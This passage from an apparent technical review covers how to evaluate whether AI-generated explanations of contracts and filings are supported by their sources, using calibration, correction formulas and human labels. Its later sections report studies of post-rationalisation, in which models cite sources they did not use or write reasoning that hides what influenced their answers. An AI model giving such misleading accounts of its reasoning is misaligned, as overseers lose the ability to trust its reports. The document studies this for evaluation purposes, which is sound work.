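The share of inconsistent texts does differ this much in practice. *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists it as 10.2% in AggreFact-CNN and 93.4% in Polytope, although both of these standard test sets consist of summaries of news articles. With the same two percentages as before, a text scoring 0.95 would have a 96% chance of being supported in AggreFact-CNN and a 16% chance in Polytope.

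Changes in the share of supported claims affect comparisons between tools. If a new explanation model makes half as many errors as its predecessor, a calibration fitted to the old model will underestimate how likely the new model's claims are to be supported. Evaluators can adjust for this if they know the new share, and the same arithmetic underlies the use of human labels to correct a reported rate.

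### Calibration on unfamiliar text

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained two NLI models on SNLI's photo captions and tested them on MNLI's wider range of English. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 73.5%, and its ECE rose from 2.5% to 7.0%. The ECE of RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pre-training, rose from 1.9% to 3.6%. A temperature fitted on the captions lowered ECE on MNLI to 3.6% for BERT and 1.5% for RoBERTa.

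That result did not hold for a larger shift. On a deliberately difficult test of choosing how a passage continues, a temperature fitted on an easier version left BERT's ECE at about 12.8%. The difficult test needed a temperature of 3.61, while the easier version needed 0.99. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards a target such as 90% for the correct label instead of 100%, reduced the ECE to 5.7%. However, it made calibration worse on text like the training data and did not help RoBERTa on MNLI. An evaluator without labelled contracts cannot know in advance whether contracts are a small or large shift.

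More recent figures vary widely. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports an ECE between 0.10 and 0.17 for an entailment-based confidence score on individual claims, measured against whether the claims were true. A variant of the score had an ECE of 0.10 on biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.30 on those written by a Llama 4 model. Calibration can therefore change with the model that writes the text, even when the subject stays the same.

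Training a model on the kind of document it will check can improve its calibration. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.03 for BERT models trained on such reports, except for one very small model, compared with 0.085 to 0.185 for three general language models. Radiology reports are more uniform than contracts, so a verifier trained on legal text might not be as well calibrated.

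No study has calibrated NLI scores on explanations of legal documents. The closest evidence comes from Baratov and colleagues, who found discouraging results for label probabilities on ContractNLI that rescaling would do little to improve. A published cut-off or temperature for legal explanations is therefore a guess unless its developer supplies labelled results.

The closest study on financial text covers a different task, named entity recognition. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the names of people, organisations and places in SEC filings, then tested them on filings, financial news and general tweets. The BERT model's confidence separated right from wrong answers very well on filings (AUC 0.92), but not much better than guessing on news (0.63) or tweets (0.62). Yet its ECE improved from 0.10 on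 filings to 0.07 on both news and tweets, so an evaluator who monitored only ECE would have concluded that the model worked well on the new text.

### When the verifier only answers yes or no

A prompted language model often gives a verdict without a probability, so there is no score to rescale, but it still has a tendency to accept or to flag. *FinVerBench* measured this tendency by asking fourteen language models whether sets of financial statements contained an error. The sets were statements from 43 large US companies and copies of them with one figure altered.

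Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the 43 clean sets. Seven other models, including GPT-5.5, flagged all 43, and two more flagged 41. These nine models also caught at least 98% of the altered sets, but that rate is misleading if reported without the false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4's successor, Sonnet 4.6, was among the seven, so upgrading the model behind a checking tool can reverse the tool's behaviour. A company should repeat the test with clean examples after every upgrade.

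In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the model found a real difference but misinterpreted it, rather than making an arithmetic mistake. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference came from assets that the simplified statement did not list. The prompt contributed to these false alarms by instructing the models to check relationships that hold only when every item is shown. The results therefore apply to these models with this prompt, and better instructions might remove many of the false alarms.

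Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record is also uncertain. It raised no false alarms in 43 attempts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%. It caught all 62 altered sets at first, but some altered figures had decimals that gave them away. After the benchmark's author rounded those figures like the rest of the statement, the model caught 79%.

### Subtracting a document's background scores

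HaluMap, proposed by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, includes a step they call calibration, which corrects for source sentences that get odd scores against almost anything. It doesn't turn the scores into probabilities. HaluMap first scores pairs of source and generated sentences, as SummaC does, and then compares the source sentences with one another. Since a document rarely contradicts itself, Chen and colleagues treat contradictions between its sentences as noise. HaluMap averages each source sentence's scores against the rest of the document and subtracts that average from its scores against the generated text. If a source sentence scores 0.85 for entailing a claim but averages 0.30 against the rest of its document, the corrected score is 0.55.

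The subtraction raised balanced accuracy from 74.4% to 75.8% on five sets of summaries and from 67.8% to 69.6% on LLM-AggreFact, where a small MiniCheck model reached 74.7%. The subtraction itself needs no labels, but the resulting score can be negative and has no fixed relation to the probability that a claim is supported, so the evaluator still has to choose a cut-off using labelled claims.

The assumption that contradictions between a document's own clauses are noise is also less reliable for contracts. A clause that begins "Notwithstanding anything else in this agreement" is meant to override other clauses, so a classifier may find that it contradicts many of them. Subtracting those contradictions could hide a real conflict between the clause and an explanation that ignored it.

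### Sending uncertain claims to a person

An evaluator can set two cut-offs on the verifier's score, accept claims above the upper one, reject those below the lower one, and send the rest to a lawyer or analyst. Coverage is the share of claims accepted or rejected without human review. Lower coverage should mean fewer errors among those claims but more human work.

In the example of 200 claims, a verifier with a single cut-off of 0.5 covers every claim and gets 58 wrong, an error rate of 29%. If a lawyer reviews the 60 claims that score about 0.6, the verifier's coverage falls to 70% and it makes 28 errors on the other 140, or 20%. If the lawyer also reviews the 40 low-scoring claims, coverage falls to 50% but the error rate stays at 20%, because the remaining 100 claims include 20 unsupported ones that scored 0.95. At $50 per claim, reviewing those 40 costs an extra $2,000 and catches none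 of those 20 unsupported claims.

Referral works only as well as the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and Zheng and colleagues show that this separation can be much weaker on some kinds of text than on others. On filings, a small Qwen model made at least one mistake in 34.3% of sentences, but in fewer than 2% of the 40% where it was most confident. On financial news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, and only if the model decided a small share of the sentences. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained a mistake, and no cut-off separated out a usable group of correct ones.

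One measure of confidence was how often the model gave the same answer in five attempts. On both news and tweets, answers in the highest confidence band were less reliable than the lower bands would suggest, because the model repeated the same mistakes. Zheng and colleagues recommend first checking whether a document resembles the text used for calibration, and sending it straight to a person if it does not, but they did not build or test such a check.

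Claims with high scores need some human checking too. If a lawyer sees only the uncertain ones, nobody will notice when the verifier starts giving high scores to a new kind of error. A small random sample of accepted claims would catch this and give the evaluator fresh labels for updating the cut-off. Before adopting referral by score, an evaluator should also check that it works better than referring the same number of claims at random, because in Do Rosario and Atef's experiment it did not.

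## Checking the metric against human labels and correcting reported rates

Even a calibrated verifier makes errors, so the share of claims it passes differs from the share that the source supports. To measure the difference, an evaluator needs a validation sample of explanations from the intended use, labelled by qualified people. The evaluator can use the labels to estimate how often the verifier passes unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones, then correct the reported share with a simple formula. If the verifier is weak, though, an estimate from the labels alone can be more accurate than the corrected figure.

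### Drawing the sample

The explanations should come from the system being tested, run on the kind of document it will be used on. Invented errors take less work to collect, but they may be easier or harder to spot than the system's own. The evaluator should also take claims from many documents. Claims about the same contract tend to share errors, so 300 claims from ten contracts provide less information than 300 claims from a hundred.

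Lawyers should label claims about contracts, and accountants or analysts should label claims about filings. They need a written standard that specifies which text counts as the premise, whether they may use professional knowledge, how much rounding to allow, and whether a missing exception makes a claim wrong. On the ContractNLI examples that Wang and colleagues relabelled, the share of entailed hypotheses differed by 14 percentage points between a lawyer's reading and strict logic, so two careful annotators without a shared standard could differ by that much.

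Annotators should not see the verifier's verdict, because seeing it biases their labels towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations for products outside a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model judge's verdict. The specialists who checked *FinGround* worked blind.

At least two people should label some of the same claims independently, and the evaluator should report how often they agreed before they discussed their differences. Kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about documents with many versions. Two annotators checked 40 of the paper's reference answers and agreed on 39, yet kappa was only 0.79. Nearly all the answers were correct, so the annotators would have agreed on most of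 them by chance, and a single disagreement lowered kappa sharply. Raw agreement and the counts for each label help readers interpret kappa.

A random sample may contain very few of the errors that matter most. If 10% of claims lack support and the verifier passes 30% of those, a random sample of 300 will contain only about nine unsupported claims that passed. The evaluator can add claims that the verifier passed, claims on which two verifiers disagree, and claims of types known to be difficult, such as clauses with exceptions or restated figures.

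Oversampling distorts the reported rates unless the evaluator weights each group by its true size. Stuhlmann and colleagues oversampled answers on which a language-model judge and an NLI model disagreed. They checked 77 rejected answers by hand and found that the judge had wrongly rejected 23 of them, or 30%. After weighting, the estimate fell to 5.5%, because most of those errors came from a group that made up a twentieth of all rejected answers.

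The evaluator must also measure the verifier's error rates on labels that were not used to choose its cut-off or temperature, just as ECE must be measured on claims that were not used for fitting. The evaluator should split the data by document, because otherwise the same clause could appear in both sets.

### The correction formula

Let s be the share of supported claims that the verifier passes, and f its false entailment rate. The claims that pass are a mixture of supported and unsupported ones:

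observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, to estimate how many people have a disease when the test makes mistakes. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues proposed using it for language models that grade text.

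Suppose an explanation tool produces 1,000 claims, of which 700 are supported. The verifier passes 89% of supported claims (s = 0.89) and 49% of unsupported ones (f = 0.49). This f is about the rate at which the weakest model on PARCEL accepted claims with missing support. The verifier passes 623 supported claims and 147 unsupported ones, so the observed rate is 77%, and 19% of the claims it passes are unsupported. The formula gives (0.77 − 0.49) ÷ (0.89 − 0.49) = 70%, which is the true rate.

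With these error rates, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below about 82% and too low when it is above. A tool with a true rate of 95% would score only 87%. Differences between tools also shrink, because the verifier's errors reduce a 10-point difference in true rates to a 4-point difference in observed rates.

The formula corrects the total but does not identify the 147 unsupported claims that passed. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. Its overall rate was therefore off by only 4 points, but these figures imply that it was wrong on 12% of cases.

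### How uncertain the corrected rate is

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate s and f. Suppose lawyers label 300 other claims, drawn at random from the same tool's output, and find that 210 are supported and 90 are not. The verifier passes 187 of the 210 and 44 of the 90, which gives the same s and f as before. But with only 90 unsupported claims, the estimate of f is accurate only to within about 10 points. The corrected rate is 76% if f is really 0.39 and 60% if it is 0.59.

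Those two figures allow only for the uncertainty in f. The full calculation also includes the uncertainty in s and in the observed rate:

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + r² × s(1 − s) ÷ a + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f) ÷ b] ÷ (s − f)²

Here p is the observed rate on n claims, r is the corrected rate, and a and b are the numbers of labelled claims with and without support. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of r. In the example, it runs from roughly 57% to 83%. The interval is very wide when the verifier can barely distinguish supported from unsupported claims, because the variance formula divides by (s − f)².

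*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) includes a medical example of how imprecise a corrected rate can be when it relies on few labels. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction reduced this rate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate of how often uninfected people test negative was based on only 32 people.

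The formula can also return impossible values. If the verifier in the example had passed only 45% of the claims, the corrected rate would be −10%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue fell below zero because one error rate was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to correct GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two review comments were similar, and replaces negative results with zero. An evaluator who does this should still report the negative result, because it may mean that the error rates don't apply to the new text.

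The same study has a good method for calculating intervals. It repeatedly resamples whole papers, along with the error rates measured on 164 hand-labelled pairs, and records how much the corrected figure varies. An evaluator of contract explanations could resample whole contracts in the same way to account for errors shared by claims about the same contract.

### Using the labels directly

The 300 labels also give a direct estimate. The lawyers found support for 210 claims, or 70%, with a 95% interval from 65% to 75%. This interval is much narrower than the one from the correction, so an evaluator who wants one figure for this tool would do better to use the labels alone.

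Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than the labels alone. If a verifier is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, and 90% of the claims are supported, it must be about 93% accurate to meet their condition, even with unlimited claims to score. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven model judges they tested met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model answers.

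Prediction-powered inference combines the labels and the verifier's scores. The evaluator takes a random sample of the claims for labelling, measures how far the verifier's pass rate is from the human rate on that sample, and adjusts its pass rate on the full set by the same amount:

estimate = verifier's rate on all claims + (human rate − verifier's rate) on the sample

Suppose the verifier had passed 80% of the 1,000 claims instead of 77%, but still passed 77% of the labelled sample, where the human rate is 70%. Its rate on the sample is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 7, or 73%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give 77.5%, because it divides the extra 3 points by 0.4 and adds the resulting 7.5 points to 70%.

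A refined version called PPI++ gives the verifier less influence when it is weak:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (verifier's rate on all claims − its rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value in the example is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 71%. The verifier's scores on 1,000 more claims would narrow the margin of error only slightly, from 5.2 points to about 4.8. A better verifier would narrow it more. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the methods and found that PPI++ generally gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula from the same labels.

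If the explanation tool improves, the share of supported claims will change, and both the direct estimate and prediction-powered inference will need new labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula can still use the old labels if s and f stay the same. For a single report on one tool, prediction-powered inference is the better choice. For monthly monitoring, the evaluator could use the Rogan–Gladen formula and label a small new sample each month to check that s and f have not changed.

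### Why borrowed error rates are risky

Values of s and f measured on news summaries, like a cut-off, may not apply to contracts. Values measured for one explanation tool may not apply to another, even if both explain the same contracts.

Suppose tool A has a true rate of 70% and tool B has a true rate of 65%. The verifier's s is 0.89 for both, but f is 0.49 for A and 0.69 for B, because B copies more of the source. The observed rates are 77% for A and 82% for B. If the evaluator corrects both with A's error rates, the corrected rates are 70% for A and 82.5% for B. B is actually 5 points worse than A, but it appears 5 points better before the correction and 12.5 points better after it.

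This happened when Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions, using language models to judge the answers. On biology questions, the difference between s and f for one judge, Mistral Large, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. With shared error rates, the comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring s and f separately for each model before deciding whether to share them, but this requires many of the labels that sharing would save.

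The hand check by Stuhlmann and colleagues gives a similar reason for caution. They found nine answers that the judge had wrongly accepted, all among the 30 accepted answers they checked from one system, TG-RAG. Correcting every system's score with a pooled error rate would have lowered the other systems' scores too much and TG-RAG's too little.

### Three checks against human judgment

The correlation of 0.304 between entailment scores and human ratings in *Faithful by Design* came from only 51 clinical trial summaries, so the true correlation could be very different. A standard way to calculate the interval is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

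z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)] = 0.314

The standard error on this scale is 1 ÷ √(51 − 3), or 0.144, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.031 to 0.597. Converting back gives an interval of 0.03 to 0.53 for the correlation. The metric could therefore be anything from nearly useless to better than the one Maynez and colleagues tested on news summaries. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.1 would take roughly 320 summaries.

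A single annotator rated all 51, so some of the disagreement may come from the annotator's own inconsistency. For unsupported claims, the most common fault, the correlation was −0.058, with an interval from about −0.33 to 0.22. The study then used the metric to test whether giving the models related research abstracts made 1,800 summaries more faithful. The average entailment score rose by 0.0125, an increase that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But the evidence that a higher score means a more faithful summary still comes from the 51 ratings, not the 1,800 scores.

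Stuhlmann and colleagues used a better design, in which a GPT-5.4 judge marked 17,377 answers about software documentation as right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. An NLI model then scored the same answers, accepting an answer only if it and the reference entailed each other. The researchers hand-checked 306 answers without knowing either model's verdict or which system had written each answer.

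| Judge | NLI model | Answers | Checked by hand | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | 5,283 | 63 | 0 |
| Accepted | Rejected | 4,521 | 166 | 9 |
| Rejected | Accepted | 405 | 38 | 22 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 7,168 | 39 | 1 |

The NLI model rejected 4,521 answers that the judge accepted. The researchers checked 166 of these and found that the judge's verdict was correct for 157. When the four groups are weighted by size, an estimated 57% of all the answers were right. The judge accepted 56% and the NLI model 33%. By the same calculation, the judge's verdict was correct for about 96% of answers and the NLI model's for about 73%.

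The NLI model had a false entailment rate of about 2%, but it passed only about 55% of the right answers. Requiring entailment in both directions probably explains much of the low pass rate, because a correct answer fails if it adds or omits a detail. An ordinary check of source support runs in one direction and should be less strict. Still, reporting the 33% as the share of right answers would have been less accurate than reporting the more lenient judge's figure. Both methods put the same two systems at the top.

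Perez also found that a judge can rank systems well while misestimating their error rates. For *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026), a person and Claude Fable 5.1 each labelled 2,203 claims that sixteen model configurations had made about city neighbourhoods. They agreed on 85.0% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.685. Claude chose the more severe label in 65% of their disagreements, but they ranked the configurations by error rate almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Claude's labels would therefore support a claim that one model makes fewer errors than another, but the error rates calculated from them would be too high by this person's standard. A second human annotator would have helped to show whether that standard was typical.

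### A score of zero

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (Hasan, 2026) tested four models on 100 questions about outbreaks of COVID-19, dengue and two other diseases in Bangladesh. A BART model trained on MNLI compared each answer with a passage from a World Health Organization report or journal article. It labelled none of GPT-4's answers as entailed, 38% as contradictions and the rest as neutral.

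Taken literally, GPT-4's entailment rate of 0% means that the passages supported none of its answers. Hasan suggests that GPT-4's training rewards confident, fluent answers over careful ones. However, Llama 3 also has an entailment rate of 0% in the results table, with fewer contradictions than GPT-4, so a habit peculiar to GPT-4 can't explain the rate. Gemini Pro had both the highest entailment rate, 22%, and the highest contradiction rate, 43%.

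The classifier may be the cause. Each answer got a single label, so one true detail missing from the passage could make an otherwise supported answer neutral. Such details are likely because the study tested what the models could recall about past outbreaks. If the classifier labelled only 2% of supported answers as entailed, there would be a 13% chance of getting no entailments even if the passages supported all 100 of GPT-4's answers.

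No correction can settle this without human labels. When the observed rate is zero, the formula returns a negative number if f is positive. If f is zero, it returns zero whatever the value of s. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, also concluded that a judge's report of no defects sets no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. A public health specialist could largely resolve the question by comparing 30 of GPT-4's answers with the passages. If 15 had support, the 0% would reflect BART's failure to detect it rather than GPT-4's performance.

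Hasan's other evidence can't replace those labels. The scores from language-model judges were synthetic because a results file was missing. Hasan also cites a correlation of 0.906 between the NLI score and a combined factual score as evidence that the combined score is valid. But the NLI score makes up half of the combined score, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

### Errors in benchmark labels

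Public benchmarks provide free human labels, but some are wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, used four language models to check 1,749 examples from fourteen benchmarks, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 344 examples where a model's verdict differed from the human label and its reasoning passed three further model checks. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the full set) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%).

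Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the verifiers. The table gives the macro-F1 scores of the top five.

| Verifier | Before | After | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | Stayed 1st |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd to 5th |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd to 2nd |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4th to 3rd |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5th to 4th |

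These models are old now, but the benchmarks are still in use. The leading systems on LLM-AggreFact are much closer together than the verifiers in this table, so label errors could easily determine their ranking. The errors were worst in AggreFact-CNN, where the sample had 47 summaries labeled unsupported before the review and only 21 afterwards. A verifier can therefore be marked wrong on that dataset for a correct answer.

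The new ranking is also biased. Seo and colleagues looked only at examples where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label, so they could not find errors that all four shared with the original annotators. They also read the models' reasoning before deciding, which may have persuaded them in some close cases. They left the four models out of the ranking, but the other large language models, which rose relative to MiniCheck, probably make similar judgments.

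The two reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 examples. These were the hardest cases, so agreement on ordinary claims should be much higher. Evaluators should still let annotators mark a claim as ambiguous, because forcing a choice makes a real disagreement about the text look like an error by the verifier.

### When one model family writes, labels and judges

An evaluator may use one family of models to write the explanations, label the validation sample and judge the claims. If the models share a blind spot, the writing model makes an error, the labelling model marks it as supported, and the judging model appears correct when it accepts the error.

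Suppose a set of explanations contains 100 unsupported claims, and the model that labels them identifies only 70. The judge marks 40 of the 100 as entailed, including all 30 that the labelling model missed. The judge's false entailment rate is 40%, but measured against those labels it appears to be 10 out of 70, or 14%. More labels from the same model would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

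A judge is not always more lenient toward a model from its own family. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed a fact in the source passages for 300 questions and had GPT, Grok and Gemini models answer from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, which let the researchers compare each model's verdict on its own answer with the other two models' verdicts on that answer. On the 275 questions that passed the researchers' checks, models caught planted errors in their own answers about as often as the other models did. The difference was −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 1.7).

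Results varied by model. GPT and Grok each caught nearly 4 points fewer errors in their own answers, though either difference could be due to chance, while Gemini caught 6 points more. The planted errors also came from altered passages, not from the models' own false beliefs. When a model makes an error because it misunderstands a legal rule, the error is harder for it to catch, since it will probably misunderstand the rule again when it acts as judge.

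The results for other errors are less reassuring. When an answer avoided the planted error, the model that wrote it flagged it 4.3 points less often than the other two models did. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this to labels that recorded only whether an answer contained the planted error, while the judges checked for any error. But when a person reviewed 25 of the flags on such answers, 22 identified a different, real error. If that is typical, a model that flags fewer of its own answers is missing real errors in them. The review was too small and selective to settle the question, and GPT-5.4 both supplied the labels and served as one of the judges.

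It is safest to have people label the validation sample and to use a judge from a different model family than the writer, as Perez did. If the evaluator must use the same family, human labels still let them measure the problem by comparing the judge's false entailment rate on its own family's explanations with its rate on others'.

### What to report

This table lists the information a reader needs to interpret a faithfulness figure, filled in for the invented example. The entries for the documents, cut-off and annotators' agreement are new.

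| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and text | Version and date of the explanation tool; 1,000 claims about 200 confidentiality agreements |
| Premise | The relevant clause, with definitions and cross-references |
| Standard of support | A lawyer's reading; a missing exception counts as an error |
| Verifier | Name, version, prompt and cut-off, with the cut-off chosen on separate agreements |
| Human labels | Two lawyers; 300 randomly chosen claims; 91% agreement before discussion |
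| Supported claims passed | 187 of 210 |
| Unsupported claims passed | 44 of 90 |
| Observed rate | 77% |
| Estimated true rate | 70%, with a 95% interval from 65% to 75%, from the labels alone |
| Types of failure | Separate counts for neutral and contradicted claims |
| Claims left out | Number of opinions, advice and unclear claims set aside |

A report comparing two tools needs to give the error counts for each tool and an interval for the difference between them. If the sample was not random, the report should also give the size of each group and the weights.

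Many published results include only the observed rate, but readers can still try plausible error rates in the formula. For the verifiers tested on legal and financial text, s is typically between 0.80 and 0.95 and f between 0.10 and 0.50. With values in those ranges, an observed rate of 77% could mean that the source supports anywhere from 60% to 96% of the claims.

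## Whether a supported explanation shows how the model reached its answer

Even a perfect verifier's score does not show how the model reached its answer, because the verifier receives only the source and the explanation. Suppose two models read the confidentiality clause and give identical explanations of why the recipient has 30 days to return its copies. One model worked out the answer from the clause, while the other answered "30 days" because that period was common in its training data, then looked for wording that matched. The verifier would give both explanations the same score.

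### Each property without the other

Source support is whether a text backs up an explanation, while reasoning faithfulness is whether the explanation reflects the model's computation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction for citations. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory, then cite a retrieved document that agrees. The document supports the answer but played no part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

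An explanation can also fail the support check yet show how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model misreads the exception for legally required copies as protecting only the party that disclosed the information. It gives the explanation "The exception does not apply to the recipient, so the recipient may keep nothing." The clause contradicts this explanation, but the explanation accurately describes the model's mistake. An engineer trying to fix the model would learn more from it than from a correct explanation that the model had not used.

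Wallat and colleagues' formal definition of a faithful citation requires both support and causal influence, so it would exclude the misreading. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, focus on the causes. They require that the stated steps matter to the answer, that the answer depend on them, and that the explanation disclose every critical cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but do not strictly require it. An entailment score does not measure any of the three causal conditions.

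### Changing the input

Researchers usually test reasoning faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into an input until the model's answer changed, then checked whether the explanation of the new answer mentioned those words. One of their models compared a caption about a man in a black suit with the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" and answered "neutral". When they changed "suit" to "blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue".

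The test found failures of this kind for up to 37% of caption pairs and up to 59% of commonsense questions, depending on the model. These figures depend partly on how many insertions the researchers tried, and a longer search would probably have found more failures, so they don't estimate the overall share of unfaithful explanations.

In the loan example, an evaluator would change only the applicant's postcode. If the refusal became an approval and the new explanation mentioned only the applicant's steady job, the explanation would fail.

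The test assumes that the inserted words caused the change and that a faithful explanation has to mention them. But Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion can shift the model's focus to another part of the input. An explanation that omits one cause may also describe others accurately.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise the second objection against a similar test, in which researchers put a hint suggesting an answer in the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint's influence. Barez and colleagues cite rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Zaman and Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test were faithful according to other tests. Using more computation to generate answers raised the rate at which models mentioned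 the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. The objection is persuasive for long reasoning that has to leave something out, but less so for a loan refusal, where omitting the deciding factor defeats the purpose of the explanation.

The test can also be too lenient. An explanation that repeats the whole input will mention any inserted word, so copying can do well on this test and also get a high entailment score. Current language models can also give different answers to the same input on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests need to account for this variation. To do so, an evaluator can run the unedited input several times and record how often the answer changes.

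### Removing or moving the evidence

An evaluator can also delete the clause that an explanation cites and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, this suggests that the model didn't rely on the clause, but only if it had no other way to reach the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answers 12, perhaps because it has memorised the fact. With a contract, the answer may stay the same because the contract states the duty twice or because the model guesses a common term correctly.

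A changed answer is ambiguous too. Barez and colleagues warn that edited reasoning may be so unlike a model's normal text that the model behaves unpredictably. Deleting clause 9 from a contract that still refers to it could have the same effect, so replacing the clause with an ordinary one that has different terms would be a better test.

Wallat and colleagues left the evidence in place and added a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model built to cite its sources, to another passage. They then checked whether the model now cited that passage for the same statement. It did so in 12% of cases when the passage was random and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. They assumed that the added words would not change how the model found its answer, but they could not verify this without examining its internal states.

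Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with smaller models and added a control without the planted words. In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers copied "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still available.

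After matching words were planted in a relevant but previously uncited passage, the study's main model moved its citation to that passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited all of these without the planted words and 79% to 90% of them with the planted words, so the high rate after planting doesn't show that the words attracted the citations. A moved citation shows that matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful, because the model may have used the article it originally cited.

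### Editing the explanation

A third approach is to rewrite the explanation so that it supports a different answer, then give it to the model with the original question. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind, which counts an explanation as faithful if the model switches to the new answer. The test assumes that a model which follows an explanation in its prompt also relied on the original one when it first answered. A model that follows any explanation it is given would therefore always pass. The test would also fail a model that had relied on its original explanation but detected the error in the rewritten one.

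Dhaini and colleagues compared this test with a score that combines three others, including one that removes important words from the input. The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations. Part of this disagreement comes from the cut-off, because the researchers always counted the top quarter on the combined score as faithful. If the rewriting test passed three-quarters of all the explanations, the measures would disagree on at least half of them. Still, if an evaluator reports only one such test, another reasonable test might contradict the result.

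*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids editing the explanation and tests whether it helps to predict the model's answers to similar questions:

simulatability gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

The paper reports that models' explanations improve predictions of how the models will treat new cases. However, an explanation could do this by supplying facts about the subject rather than by describing the model's reasoning.

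### "Cited but Not Consulted"

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran the closest test on legal text. They asked models to reason step by step, name the clause or law they relied on, and give a verdict. They then kept the facts fixed and asked about a different clause or law.

For the ContractNLI confidentiality agreements, the target was a clause on giving notice when the law compels disclosure, and the control was a clause on not soliciting the other party's staff or business. For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the main comparison was between Article 8, on private and family life, and Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. Each model received 30 cases per comparison, half with a positive answer for the target and half with a negative one.

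The study uses three main measures:

- Surface engagement is the share of cases in which the reasoning names the clause or article in the question.
- Verdict-swap sensitivity is the share of cases in which the verdict differs between the target and the control.
- Post-commitment re-engagement is the share of cases in which the model names the clause or article again once its verdict has settled. To find that point, the researchers decoded a provisional verdict from the model's internal state after each sentence and took the earliest sentence from which it no longer changed.

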